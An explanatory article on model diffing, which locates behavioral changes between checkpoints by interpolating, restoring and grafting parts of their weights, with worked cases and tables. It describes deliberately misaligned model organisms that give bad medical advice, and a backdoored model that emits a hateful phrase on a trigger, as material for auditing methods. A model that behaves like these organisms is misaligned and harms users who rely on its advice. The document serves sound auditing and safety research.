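# Localizing behavioral changes between model checkpoints by merging and interpolating parts of their weights

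## Checkpoints, weight differences and hybrid models

A language model is a fixed series of arithmetic operations whose results depend on billions of stored numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights, and a checkpoint is a copy of them saved at one point during training. If two checkpoints of the same model respond differently to the same text, the difference in their weights is the whole cause. One way to find which weights are responsible is to build a hybrid model, with some weights from each checkpoint, and test which behavior it shows. Developers use much the same arithmetic in model merging to combine several trained models into one, but here the purpose is to diagnose a change in behavior.

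The LessWrong post *function vectors as a model diffing tool* describes a typical case in a small experiment. It compares Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight chat model, with a copy that other researchers had trained further on bad medical advice. Both models answered 36 medical questions, and another language model graded the answers without knowing which model wrote them. It rated 30 of the original's answers safe and one unsafe, compared with three safe and 29 unsafe for the copy. The researchers planted this fault on purpose, so the copy is a model organism, which is a model with a known defect built for testing audit methods. In a real audit, the auditor would have only an earlier set of weights that gives sound advice and a later set that does not, and would have to find out what the training run did.

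Interpretability researchers call this problem model diffing. Evan Hubinger's 2019 post *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* gave an early public description of it, and Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread later traced the idea to OpenAI's Clarity team in 2018. It is analogous to software review, where a reviewer reads only the lines that changed since the last approved version. The Clarity team also played an "auditing game", in which one researcher altered a network and another had to identify the change without seeing the original, which is much harder than comparing the two networks.

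In *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change*, Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026) call for comparisons that explain what changed, when, why it had the effect it did, and which interventions reverse it. They argue that rules such as the EU AI Act already push providers toward this kind of evidence after a substantial modification. A list of the weights that changed most would be far from enough. In the medical case, the components that training altered most were not the ones that changed the behavior (the rank correlation was −0.167), so the auditor has to intervene on components and observe the result.

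### The parts of the network

Nearly all current language models are transformers. The model cuts its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each into a vector, a long list of numbers. That vector then passes through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to it. The running sum is the residual stream. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, write one layer as two additions:

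z′ = z + Attention(Norm(z))

z″ = z′ + MLP(Norm(z′))

Here z is the stream entering the layer, z″ is the stream leaving it, and Norm rescales the values. The attention step carries information between token positions. It has several attention heads working in parallel. Each head has its own query weights, which help determine the positions it draws on, and its own output weights, which determine what it adds to the stream. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) treats each position separately. It consists of neurons, each of which computes one number from the stream and adds a fixed vector scaled by that number. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers, each with 28 heads and 18,944 neurons, for a total of 784 heads and about 530,000 neurons.

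After the last layer, the model converts the stream into one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further, usually on a much smaller and narrower body of text. Full fine-tuning can move every weight. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, freezes the original weights and learns a small addition to each chosen matrix W:

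W_new = W + scale · B · A

B is tall and thin, A is short and wide, and the width they share is the rank. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, with 16.8 million entries, a rank of 32 leaves only 262,144 numbers to learn. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, worked with a bad-medical-advice model that had rank-32 additions on every matrix of every layer, 336 in all. (Emergent misalignment is the spread of bad behavior from a narrow training subject to unrelated ones.)

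### The weight difference and the hybrid formula

Write θ_base for all the weights of the earlier checkpoint and θ_ft for those of the later, fine-tuned one. The weight difference is

Δ = θ_ft − θ_base

with the subtraction done weight by weight. If a weight stood at 0.50 before fine-tuning and at 0.70 after, its entry in Δ is 0.20. Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, named this object a task vector and showed that one can scale it, subtract it or add it to other models of the same architecture. For a LoRA model, Δ equals scale · B · A in the matrices that have an addition and zero everywhere else.

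Now divide the weights into groups that do not overlap, such as layers, heads or single neurons, and write Δ_g for the part of the difference that falls in group g. A hybrid checkpoint is then

θ = θ_base + Σ_g α_g Δ_g

where α_g is the dose, the fraction of the change that group g receives. With every dose at 0 the formula returns the base checkpoint, and with every dose at 1 the fine-tuned one. At a dose of 0.5, the weight in the example above would stand at 0.60. The main methods are different choices of α.

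| Method | Dose in the chosen groups | Dose elsewhere | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpolation | one value for the whole network | the same value | how behavior changes between the checkpoints |
| Restoration | 0 | 1 | whether the change in these groups is needed |
| Graft | 1 | 0 | whether the change in these groups is enough |

Published versions of the formula differ mostly in how finely they divide the weights into groups. *From Coefficients to Directions* (2025) gives each layer its own coefficient. *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models* (Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues, 2023) gives each individual weight a coefficient of exactly 0 or 1. Intermediate coefficients can also be applied to a single group. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (2026) describes "half restoration", which sets the chosen weights midway between the two checkpoints and leaves the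 others fine-tuned.

Groups of weights can need separate scaling factors. *LARV* (2026) gives the example of a two-layer network in which the update to the first layer is harmful and the update to the second is beneficial. A single factor for the whole network scales both updates together, so no value removes the harm and keeps the benefit. But using separate factors greatly increases the number of possible hybrids. Switching each layer's update fully on or off in a 28-layer network already gives about 268 million, too many to test.

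Terminology varies between papers. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) uses "grafting" in a different sense, to mean training an update on a pre-trained checkpoint and then adding the whole update to a later, instruction-tuned checkpoint.

### Needed and enough

Restoration puts base weights back into one part of the fine-tuned checkpoint. If the bad advice stops, the change in that part was needed to produce it. A graft inserts fine-tuned weights into one part of the base checkpoint. If the bad advice appears, the change in that part was enough to produce it.

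An answer to one of these questions does not settle the other. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this with logic gates, and the example carries over to weights. Suppose the bad advice requires the changes in layers 12 and 15 together. Restoring either layer removes the advice, but grafting either one alone into the base model does not produce it. Suppose instead that either change is enough by itself. Grafting either layer then produces the advice, but restoring only one does not remove it, because the other layer still produces it. An auditor who ran only single-layer restorations would wrongly conclude that neither layer was responsible. In both cases the effect of changing one layer depends on the state of the other, which is called an interaction.

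Heimersheim and Nanda describe an example of the second kind of redundancy, in which backup attention heads take over when a researcher disables the usual ones. They cite a measurement in which the backup heads compensated for about 70% of the lost effect.

Grafting weights also tests something different from copying internal values, which is called activation patching. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) explains the difference for a single attention head. Copying the head's output from the later checkpoint into the earlier one also brings in whatever the later model's preceding layers contributed to that output. If the head's weights are copied instead, the head computes a new output from the earlier model's own residual stream. Sun and colleagues conclude that a component's outputs can look decisive because the component collects or amplifies a signal from earlier components, even when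 training made the relevant change elsewhere.

The medical case may be an example of this. Copying the base model's outputs at 17 attention heads into the retrained model made 27 of the 36 answers safe again. But according to the post, training added its update to an MLP matrix. If training changed nothing else, the 17 heads have the same weights in both checkpoints, and swapping those weights would have no effect.

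### Choosing the behavioral measure

Before building any hybrids, the auditor should set a numerical criterion for claims such as "the bad advice stops". Ciaperoni and colleagues ask for a metric and a threshold above which a change counts as a shift, both chosen in advance. In their illustration, successive versions of a medical assistant correctly recommend urgent help in 85%, 90% and 20% of emergencies, and the threshold is ten percentage points. Only the second change, a fall of 70 points, counts as a shift. In this example, however, that change is to the prompt. The weights stay the same, so Δ is zero and no hybrid could explain the fall.

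The most direct measure is the share of a model's freely written answers that a judge, usually another language model, scores beyond some cutoff. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) count an answer as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 70 for coherence. In *em-bad_medical-narrow*, the model card of a similar medical organism, the Hugging Face user cds-jb accepts coherence scores above 50. By that standard, the organism gave misaligned answers to medical questions 32.2% of the time, compared with 2.2% for its unmodified base model.

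Such rates depend on the prompts as much as on the model. Haseeb and Tahir's medical model scored 26.8% on a set of 168 prompts and 38.9% on a set of nine. The rates are also slow to collect and coarse. With 36 questions, one answer changes the result by almost three percentage points.

A logit margin takes much less compute to measure, since it needs only one pass through the model, with no sampling and no judge. It is the model's score for one next token minus its score for a rival, as in Logit("Paris") − Logit("Rome"), an example from *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023). For medical advice, the rivals could be the letters of a safe and an unsafe option in a multiple-choice question. Heimersheim and Nanda favor the margin for exploratory work because it registers partial effects too small to change the chosen answer. They also note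 that it can mislead, because an intervention that merely damages the model flattens all its preferences, which shrinks a large margin just as a real change of behavior would.

The LessWrong experiment had this problem. It added the average difference between the two models' internal values, a single direction, to the sound model. The margin in favor of safe options fell from +25.1 to −0.2, which suggested that the bad behavior had transferred fully. But nine of 15 written answers were still safe, compared with 14 before, and only two were unsafe. With a random direction of the same size, the margin was +19.9, 12 answers were safe and one was unsafe. For the 17-head repair, the margin instead understated the effect. It recovered only to +14.2, compared with the sound model's +25.6, although the written answers were nearly as safe.

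Scoring whole answers instead of single tokens still does not measure how often a model misbehaves. Haseeb and Tahir computed the average log-probability per token that a model assigns to a prepared bad answer, minus the same quantity for a good one. On ten validation prompts, training on medical, financial and sports advice raised this margin by 0.290, 0.296 and 0.290. In free writing on the larger prompt set, the same three models misbehaved at rates of 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3%. Haseeb and Tahir say that the margin does not directly estimate the rate. It makes sense to use margins for the search, which may involve thousands of hybrids, and to check the few hybrids that matter by reading what they write.

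### When two checkpoints can be mixed

The formula adds and subtracts weights position by position, so the two checkpoints must have the same architecture, with every matrix the same shape. This condition is easy to verify but not sufficient.

Each position must also have the same function in both models. Swapping neurons 10 and 500 in an MLP, along with all their incoming and outgoing weights, doesn't change what the model computes. Two networks trained separately from scratch therefore tend to hold similar functions in different places, and a hybrid of them mixes unrelated parts. Fine-tuning mostly avoids this problem because the checkpoint inherits its neurons' positions from the base model. LoRA gives some further assurance because it keeps the original weights frozen. The LessWrong author relied on this and checked that the two models agreed on the most likely next token 83% of the time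 outside medicine. The author did not assume that positions would also match after full fine-tuning without measuring it.

*Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes* (2026) tested grafts as the correspondence between donor and host weakened, using deliberately disturbed copies of the host model as donors. Grafts almost always failed when the internal representations of donor and host overlapped little. They could also fail when overlap was high. In a 24-layer model, grafts of layers 20 and 21 failed at a similarity of about 1.00, the maximum, because small mismatches so close to the output grow into large errors. Even a parent model and its child can have a barrier between them, a section of the straight line between their weights where the hybrids work badly.

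As a last condition, both checkpoints need the same tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens, and should receive the same prompt in the same format. A shared format is hard to choose when only one of them is a chat model. Chat models expect special markers around each turn, but *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*, which compared the internal values of two Gemma 2 checkpoints, found that the official markers often broke the base model. It used a plain "User" and "Assistant" layout for both models instead, but suggests that this may have hidden some features specific to chat.

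The choice of prompt format can affect results as much as a training run. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had to revise texts to an exact word count. With identical weights, it succeeded in 47.7% of cases with a plain layout and 79.0% with its own chat format. An auditor who gave each checkpoint its preferred format would measure the combined effect of the format and Δ, and could not separate the two afterwards.

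## Moving along the line between two checkpoints

The simplest hybrid gives every weight the same dose. With λ for that dose, the hybrid formula becomes

θ(λ) = θ_base + λΔ = (1 − λ)θ_base + λθ_ft

These hybrids all lie on the straight line between the two checkpoints. An auditor chooses several values of λ, computes the weights for each, gives every resulting model the same prompts, and plots the behavior as a curve against λ. The procedure involves no training, so the only significant compute it needs is for running the evaluation once per value of λ.

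Altıntaş, Bachmann and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Linear Mode Connectivity*, describe 11 evenly spaced values of λ, the fraction of the weight change applied, as the convention, though published sweeps use from about six to 30. A coarse sweep can miss an effect confined to a narrow range of λ, so it makes sense to add values wherever two neighboring results differ sharply. In a LoRA model, λ should multiply the product B · A. Scaling B and A by λ separately would apply λ² of the change, so λ = 0.5 would apply only a quarter of it.

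### Gradual changes, thresholds and dips

In *Revisiting Model Interpolation for Efficient Reasoning*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested models at points along the line between two versions of Qwen3-4B. The Instruct version (λ = 0) answers directly, and the Thinking version (λ = 1) writes out long reasoning before it answers. AIME'25 is a set of competition mathematics problems, and IFEval tests whether answers follow checkable instructions about format and length.

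| λ | AIME'25 answers with marked reasoning | AIME'25 accuracy | IFEval accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0% | 46.6% | 83.5% |
| 0.2 | 0.0% | 52.2% | 79.7% |
| 0.4 | 1.4% | 55.8% | 70.2% |
| 0.5 | 59.6% | 62.5% | 68.8% |
| 0.6 | 100.0% | 71.0% | 85.9% |
| 0.8 | 99.9% | 80.5% | 86.9% |
| 1 | 99.9% | 80.4% | 86.6% |

Mathematical accuracy rises gradually until the interpolation coefficient reaches 0.8, then levels off. Marked reasoning appears abruptly, going from almost absent at 0.4 to universal at 0.6. Instruction following declines at intermediate values and then recovers.

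Wu and colleagues divide the line into three stages. Below 0.4, the answers generally grow longer but almost never contain marked reasoning. Between 0.4 and 0.6, the marked reasoning appears and accuracy rises quickly. Above 0.6, the answers keep getting longer, but accuracy improves less and less. From 0.8 to 1, the average AIME'25 answer grows from 17,574 to 22,813 tokens and accuracy stays the same. Two other pairs went through the stages in the same order, but the middle stage ran from 0.5 to 0.8 in the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B and from 0.4 to 0.8 in a Llama-3.1-8B pair.

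The threshold depends partly on how reasoning is measured. Wu and colleagues count an answer as reasoning if it contains the marker that closes the reasoning section. One of their sample answers, from the hybrid at 0.4, contains long deliberation in the style of the Thinking model, followed by the wrong marker and a final answer, so it isn't counted as reasoning. At 0.4, the average IFEval answer had also grown from 1,174 tokens to 6,492. The model had apparently taken on much of the reasoning style before the threshold, and the change between 0.4 and 0.6 was in whether it closed its reasoning correctly. An auditor who tracked only the marker would have placed the change in style too late.

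Even a correctly measured threshold doesn't imply a switch in the weights. Suppose only two next tokens are plausible, and the first token's logit margin over the second rises linearly from −10 at λ = 0 to +10 at λ = 1. The probability of the first token is 1/(1 + e^(−margin)), which is 2% at λ = 0.3, 12% at 0.4, 50% at 0.5, 88% at 0.6 and 98% at 0.7. The written answers therefore switch within a narrow range of λ even though the margin changes at a constant rate.

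In *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation*, Yang, Si and colleagues (2026) found this combination in the same Qwen3-4B pair. They recorded the model's internal values at the reasoning marker for 50 mathematics problems and extracted the main direction in which those values varied. Position along that direction followed λ closely (correlation 0.974). But the share of answers with marked reasoning, averaged over five benchmarks, rose from 0% at λ = 0.3 to 64% at 0.5 and 100% at 0.7.

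The threshold depends on the prompts as well as the pair of checkpoints. At λ = 0.5, Yang and colleagues found marked reasoning in 83% of answers to grade-school problems and 50% of answers to problems from AIME 2024. In a second pair, built on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the figures were 71% and 0%. An auditor should therefore sweep λ separately for each kind of prompt.

The Instruct and Thinking models in these studies are siblings, so neither is an earlier version of the other. This complicates using the studies as a guide to auditing. Wu and colleagues show algebraically that raising λ adds the Thinking model's training and removes the Instruct model's training at the same rate, so a change along the line could come from either the addition or the removal. This ambiguity disappears when one checkpoint descends directly from the other.

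Style can change more evenly. In *Continuous Language Model Interpolation yields Dynamic and Controllable Text Generation*, Kangaslahti and Alvarez-Melis (2025) fine-tuned pairs of Llama-2-7B models toward opposite extremes of five attributes, such as formal and informal. They then scored how models interpolated between each pair continued 1,000 story prompts. Politeness, formality and simplicity rose roughly in proportion to the distance moved along the line between the two models. Sentiment and humor changed mostly near the middle of the line and little near the ends.

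They also trained reference models on mixtures of the two kinds of text, for example 30% formal and 70% informal, and compared each with the hybrid at the matching dose. The scores differed by an average of 0.051 on a scale from 0 to 1, so for these attributes an intermediate dose approximates the effect of training on a mixture.

### Loss barriers

A dip can have a narrow cause. Wu and colleagues attribute the early fall on IFEval to longer answers breaking the length limits in some of the prompts. A dip in general competence is more serious, because it means the hybrids themselves are damaged. Researchers measure it with the loss, the quantity that training reduces. For a language model, this is usually the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss barrier is the highest loss on the line minus the average loss of the two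 ends:

barrier = max_λ L(θ(λ)) − ½ [L(θ_base) + L(θ_ft)]

Two checkpoints are linearly mode connected if this barrier is close to zero. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) introduced the definition in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*. They applied it to classification error and treated any barrier below two percentage points as noise. *BUMP* (2026) gives a version for accuracy, which compares the lowest accuracy on the line with the average accuracy of the two checkpoints.

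This standard definition assumes that the two ends perform about equally well. In an audit they often don't, and the definition can then mislead, as the Qwen3 figures show. On IFEval, the lowest accuracy is about 16 points below the average of the ends, which reflects a real dip. On AIME'25 it is about 17 points below, but accuracy never falls along the line, and the lowest point is just the weaker model. Adilova, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023) warn about this case in *Layer-wise Linear Mode Connectivity*.

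*Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) uses a better-suited version, which compares each hybrid with the straight line between the two end losses:

barrier(λ) = L(θ(λ)) − [(1 − λ) L(θ_base) + λ L(θ_ft)]

This version, applied to accuracy with the sign reversed, still gives a barrier of about 16 points for IFEval but only about four for AIME'25. It also makes sense to measure the barrier on ordinary text or on skills that the fine-tuning was not expected to change, where the two checkpoints should perform about equally.

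A barrier makes it impossible to attribute behavior to particular weights. Suppose a model gives bad medical advice, but the hybrid at λ = 0.4 does not. If the hybrid still writes well and answers other questions correctly, then 40% of the change was too little to produce the advice. If the hybrid can barely form a sentence, the advice stopped because the hybrid can no longer answer coherently. Hybrids that mix whole layers from the two checkpoints have the same problem, since mismatched layers can also damage a model.

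Frankle and colleagues also found when barriers arise. They trained pairs of image classifiers from the same random starting weights, changing only the order and random augmentation of the examples. For all but the smallest network, error midway between the two trained classifiers rose to the level of random guessing. When they trained a single network first and then split it into two copies to train separately, the copies stayed connected if the shared training was long enough. ResNet-20 needed only 3% of its total training to be shared, and the larger ResNet-50 needed about 20%.

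Fine-tuned language models share far more than that, because they split only after pretraining. Crisostomi (2026), in *Model Merging*, attributes their better connectivity partly to the neuron positions they inherit. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) adds that such checkpoints lie closer together, which tightens the theoretical limit on how much mixing can harm performance.

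### How much training can lie between the checkpoints

Shared ancestry helps only up to a point. The clearest evidence comes from *Task Vector Descent* (Baumann, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026), which tested the line between parent and child checkpoints after very different amounts of further training.

In the first experiment, they fine-tuned all the weights of SmolLM2-1.7B-Instruct, a small chat model, on worked mathematics problems. They saved 15 checkpoints between 50 and 20,000 training steps and combined each with the original model at doses (λ) of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Accuracy on GSM8K, a test of grade-school mathematics, varied smoothly with λ for every checkpoint, with no pronounced dip even after 20,000 steps.

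The second experiment mixed released Qwen2.5 base models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion weights with their Qwen2.5-Coder descendants, which had been trained on about 5.5 trillion more tokens. At all three sizes, the hybrids did worse than both original models on programming and on general knowledge and reasoning. At 7 billion weights, the base model solved 63.4% of the programming problems and the Coder model 68.8%, while the hybrid at λ = 0.4 solved 18.2%. The average score on four general benchmarks fell to 43.8%, from 68.8% and 65.1% at the two ends.

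The two experiments used very different amounts of training data. Each of the 20,000 steps in the SmolLM2 run used 16 examples of at most 2,048 tokens, for a total of at most about 0.66 billion tokens. The Coder models received over 8,000 times as many. Interpolation stops working somewhere between these amounts, but these results don't show where. The experiments also used different model families and kinds of data, so the number of tokens may not be the only cause of the different outcomes.

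The training method can also matter. Altıntaş and colleagues trained pairs of small networks from shared random weights. For one eight-layer network, the error barrier was 0.06 percentage points with plain gradient descent and 74 points with Adam, the type of optimizer most language models use. Gradually raising the learning rate from a low starting value reduced the barriers, and harder data enlarged them. These networks had no shared pretraining, so the sizes of the barriers do not carry over to fine-tuning. The results still suggest that a token count alone is not enough to tell whether a pair is safe to mix.

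The similarity of the weights can't establish that two checkpoints are connected either. Connectivity depends on how the hybrids perform, so the only way to establish it is to run them. Yang and colleagues infer that the Qwen3-4B pair is connected from a cosine similarity above 0.99 in every layer, meaning that the two models' weights point in almost the same direction. Yet this pair has the 16-point dip on IFEval.

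An ordinary fine-tuning run is therefore a good candidate for these methods, unlike a long second round of pretraining. If a lab has saved intermediate checkpoints, an auditor could split a long run into shorter segments and sweep each separately.

### Averaging one layer or several

Adilova and colleagues asked whether a barrier between two networks also exists for each layer. They replaced a single layer of one network with the average of that layer in both networks and left the rest unchanged. In ResNet18, an image classifier, averaging the whole networks produced a barrier, but averaging any single layer did not.

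They found much the same in a 12-layer GPT-like model trained on Wikipedia text, with exceptions. Some early layers produced barriers when the two models had started from different random weights and trained with a small learning rate. When the last layer shared its weights with the first, it produced a barrier as large as the whole model's. The last layer also produced a barrier, though a smaller one, in the smaller models of Pythia, a family of open language models.

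Layers that cause no barrier when averaged separately can cause one when averaged together. Adilova and colleagues added layers to the averaged group one at a time, starting from either end of ResNet18. The barrier appeared when the middle layers were added, and neither the earliest nor the latest layers caused it. Averaging sliding windows and random selections of layers gave consistent results.

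A toy model from the paper helps explain this. It has two layers of one weight each, and its loss is (1 − w₁w₂)², which is zero whenever the weights multiply to 1. If network A has weights 0.5 and 2, and network B has 2 and 0.5, both have zero loss. Averaging both weights gives 1.25 and 1.25, with a product of about 1.56 and a loss of about 0.32. If A keeps its first weight and only the second is averaged, the product is 0.625 and the loss is about 0.14, less than half the loss from averaging both.

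Averaging only A's first weight with B's is much worse, with a loss of 2.25. Replacing that weight completely with B's makes the product 4 and the loss 9, about 28 times the highest loss anywhere on the line between the networks. So low loss along the line between two whole models doesn't guarantee low loss when a single layer is swapped. Adilova and colleagues prove that for networks without nonlinear steps, the loss is convex, or bowl-shaped, as one layer moves from its old weights to its new ones. No intermediate mix can then have a higher loss than the worse of the two ends. But one of those ends is the model with the layer fully swapped, and the theorem doesn't limit that model's loss.

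In their experiments on vision transformers, which are image models, moving a layer toward the other model did much more damage than moving it the same distance in a random direction. An auditor who used random noise of equal size as a control for the general damage from a swap would therefore tend to underestimate that damage.

### Doses above 1 and amplified logits

λ can also be set below 0 or above 1. At a dose of 1.5, a weight that fine-tuning moved from 0.50 to 0.70 would be 0.80. The hybrid then exaggerates the effects of training, which can make a faint change visible. A negative dose moves the weights away from the fine-tuned model. Contrastive weight steering applies the same kind of scaling to the difference between two models fine-tuned toward opposite behaviors.

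On the lines between their pairs of Llama-2 models, Kangaslahti and Alvarez-Melis found that style scores mostly kept changing predictably for doses from about −1 to about 2. Outside that range, the scores became erratic, the text became more repetitive, and the models grew sharply worse at predicting ordinary text. The safe range could differ for another pair, so an auditor should track the quality of the text along with the behavior.

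The same idea works on a model's outputs, with no change to its weights. The interpretability company Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification*, from 2025, runs both checkpoints on the same text and exaggerates the difference between their logits at every token:

logits_amplified = logits_after + α (logits_after − logits_before)

The method draws the next token from the amplified scores, adds it to the text, and repeats. An α of 0.3 corresponds to a dose of 1.3. Because probabilities are exponential in the logits, the formula multiplies each token's p_after by (p_after / p_before)^α, then rescales the results to add up to 1. If fine-tuning made a harmful word 100 times more likely, amplification with α = 0.3 raises its probability by a further factor of about four before rescaling. An answer usually needs several such words, so these factors compound.

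To test this on emergent misalignment, Goodfire fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B Instruct on mixtures of good and bad medical advice, then asked it an unrelated question about a troubled marriage. With 5% bad advice in the training data, about one answer in 10,000 was harmful. Amplification with α = 0.3 raised the rate to about one in 30, and the answers remained mostly coherent. An auditor reading 100 ordinary answers would almost certainly find no harmful ones, but would find about three in 100 amplified answers.

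In a second test, Goodfire examined OLMo 2 1B during a round of reinforcement learning. By the end of training, the model complied with a particular harmful request about once in 100 attempts. After 5% of the training, it refused in all 50,000 attempts, but its amplified version complied once in 25. The third test used a model with a backdoor, trained to repeat a hateful phrase when a trigger appeared in the prompt. Without the trigger, the phrase appeared in one answer in 5,000, and amplification with α = 1 raised this to one in 50.

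Goodfire stresses that the method detects behaviors but does not measure how common they are. In the OLMo test, for example, the amplified model complied four times as often as the fully trained one. The right α depends on how far apart the models are. The OLMo test used α = 20 because the two sets of logits still differed so little, and the same value later in training could make the text incoherent.

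Amplifying logits never mixes the weights, so unlike extrapolating weights, it needs no matching neurons and can't run into a loss barrier. The two models only have to share a vocabulary. But it requires running both models for every token, and its results can differ from those of weight mixing. Kangaslahti and Alvarez-Melis also tested a similar logit formula against their reference models, and its average error was 0.109, about twice that of the mixed weights. Amplifying logits also can't be used to test individual parts of the network, because the logits combine the contributions of all the layers.

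### Dose without location

A sweep of the whole model can show how much of the weight difference a behavior requires, and whether the behavior appears gradually or within a narrow range. It can also separate behaviors that appear at different fractions of that difference. If useful medical knowledge is present at 0.4 and bad advice appears only at 0.7, the two respond differently to the same training. A developer might then be able to compromise by using an interpolated model that has the knowledge but doesn't give the bad advice.

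A sweep along the line cannot show which weights are responsible, because each hybrid applies the same fraction λ of the change to every weight. Imagine a 28-layer model in which bad advice depends only on the change in layer 12 and increases in proportion to λ. The sweep gives a straight line, but it would give the same line if all 28 layers contributed equally. A curved result is just as ambiguous. If the advice needs the changes in layers 12 and 15 together, its strength might follow λ², reaching only a quarter of its full value at λ = 0.5. A single layer with a slow initial response could produce the same curve. Nor does a threshold at λ = 0.5 mean that changing half of the layers would be enough, because the sweep changes all of them at once.

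Yang and colleagues suggest that the reasoning behavior is located in the middle and later layers, but they base this on where the Qwen3 weights differ most. In the medical case, the size of a change was a poor guide to its effect. Finding the location requires changing different parts of the model by different amounts, either by swapping a part fully or by restoring it halfway.

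## Restoring and grafting groups of layers

Layers are the natural place to start when locating a change. Splitting a 32-layer model into four groups of eight and testing each group in both directions takes only eight hybrids. A supplementary study in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* applied restorations and grafts to three pairs of models, and the procedure below largely follows its design.

1. Fix one prompt format and one set of behavioral measures for both checkpoints. Split the test cases into a discovery set and a confirmation set with no texts in common.
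2. Partition the network into groups of neighboring layers. The final normalization and the matrix that produces the logits form a separate output group. The token embeddings need a group too if training changed them.
3. Restore each group to its base weights in the fine-tuned checkpoint, one group at a time, and run the discovery cases.
4. Graft each group from the fine-tuned checkpoint into the base checkpoint, and run the same cases.
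5. Run a sham, which uses the same replacement code but copies a checkpoint's own weights back into it. If the sham behaves differently from the untouched checkpoint, the code has a fault.
6. Run a matched control, which replaces the same number of weights in layers scattered across the network.
7. Take the groups that had a larger effect than the control and repeat them at a dose of 0.5, to see whether the effect grows with the dose.
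8. Repeat the important comparisons on the confirmation set, with pass criteria written down in advance.

The matched control is easy to get wrong. The results of Adilova and colleagues showed that random noise is too mild a substitute for real weights. Scattered layers are also a problem because eight of them can have up to 16 boundaries between old and new weights, while eight neighboring layers have at most two. If mismatches at the boundaries cause damage, the scattered control will be damaged more. This makes it harder for a restoration to count, since it has to do more harm than the control, and easier for a graft to look good, since the extra damage lowers the control's score. An equally wide run of neighboring layers elsewhere in the network avoids this problem.

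The control set must also exclude the candidate layers. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026), which swaps attention patterns between checkpoints, reports that a software error in its first run made six of eight random control sets overlap the candidate layers.

Splitting the cases helps guard against selecting an effect that was large by chance. With several groups, two directions and several measures to compare, the largest effect in the discovery set is probably an overestimate and will tend to be smaller on new cases.

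### Three model pairs tested in both directions

The supplementary study compares the base and Instruct versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 2 9B. Each model must revise a text to an exact word count. After each attempt, it receives a message with the current count, the target, the number of words to add or remove, and any required words that are missing. It succeeds if a draft meets every requirement within eight revisions.

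Most of the quicker tests look at a single revision of a fixed draft. The discovery set has 24 texts, each presented as 10 or two words too long or too short, for 96 cases. Another 48 texts give 192 confirmation cases. If the message requests a change of c words and the model makes a change of a words, the edit has the correct direction when a and c have the same sign. It expands the error when |a − c| is greater than |c|. The study also scores calibration, meaning how well the size of the edit matches the request:

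calibration = −min(|a/c − 1|, 10)

A perfect edit scores 0, and an edit that leaves the word count unchanged scores −1. Suppose the message asks for 10 more words and the model adds 30. The direction is correct, but the error has grown from 10 words to 20, so the calibration score is −2.

In Llama, the restoration screen covered four groups of eight layers and the output group, and it selected layers 8–15 (counting from zero) and the output group. Restoring either one reduced success in full revision runs, which the researchers confirmed on 360 cases not used for the selection. They conclude that the changes in these weights are needed, but leave open whether the important layers have to be adjacent.

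Grafting both layers 8–15 and the output group into the base model transferred the direction of edits (whether to add or cut), but not the ability to judge how much to add or cut. The base model edited in the correct direction in 25.0% of the discovery cases. Grafting in layers 8–15 alone raised this to 59.4%, the output group alone to 46.9%, and both together to 81.25%. An auditor who measured only direction would have reported a successful transfer. But the joint graft failed the calibration test, which required it to score at least as well as both the base model and a control made of scattered layers plus the output group. It scored 0.268 below the base model and 2.199 below the control. In full revision runs it solved 10 of 120 tasks, whereas the complete Instruct model solves about 79% of the larger test set with its own chat format.

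Probes, which are simple linear models trained to read a quantity from a network's internal values, help explain why direction was the easier part. At the last layer, probes distinguished drafts that were too long from those that were too short with 90.1% accuracy in Llama's base version and 88.0% in its Instruct version. So the base model already carried this information, even though most of its edits did not go in the correct direction. Probes for whether the required change was two words or 10 were 62.5% accurate in the base version and 85.4% accurate in the Instruct version. These results don't establish that either model uses the information when it writes.

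For Qwen, restoration and grafting gave different results. The researchers divided its 36 layers into groups of nine. On the confirmation cases, restoring layers 0–8 raised the share of edits that expanded the error by 62.0 percentage points (95% interval 50.0 to 72.9), and restoring layers 9–17 raised it by 21.4 points (10.9 to 32.8). Half doses had weaker effects, and both groups passed the comparison with the scattered control. In full revision runs, restoring layers 0–8 lowered the success rate by 6.5 points and left the final drafts an average of 77.9 words further from the target.

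This evidence alone suggests that post-training put the skill in the early layers, but none of the grafts transferred it. Grafting either group into the base model together with the output group made error-expanding edits more common, by 28.1 points in one case and 31.3 in the other. No graft passed on the discovery cases, so the researchers did not run the confirmation test.

Gemma came closest to a real transfer. Its restoration screen selected layers 21–30 and 31–41, and both effects held on the confirmation cases. Restoring layers 21–30 lowered the share of edits in the correct direction by 65.6 points. Restoring layers 31–41 raised the share that expanded the error by 33.9 points. The grafts into the base model gave these results on the discovery cases:

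| Weights grafted into Gemma 2 9B base | Correct direction | Calibration | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.0% | −8.99 | 1 of 120 |
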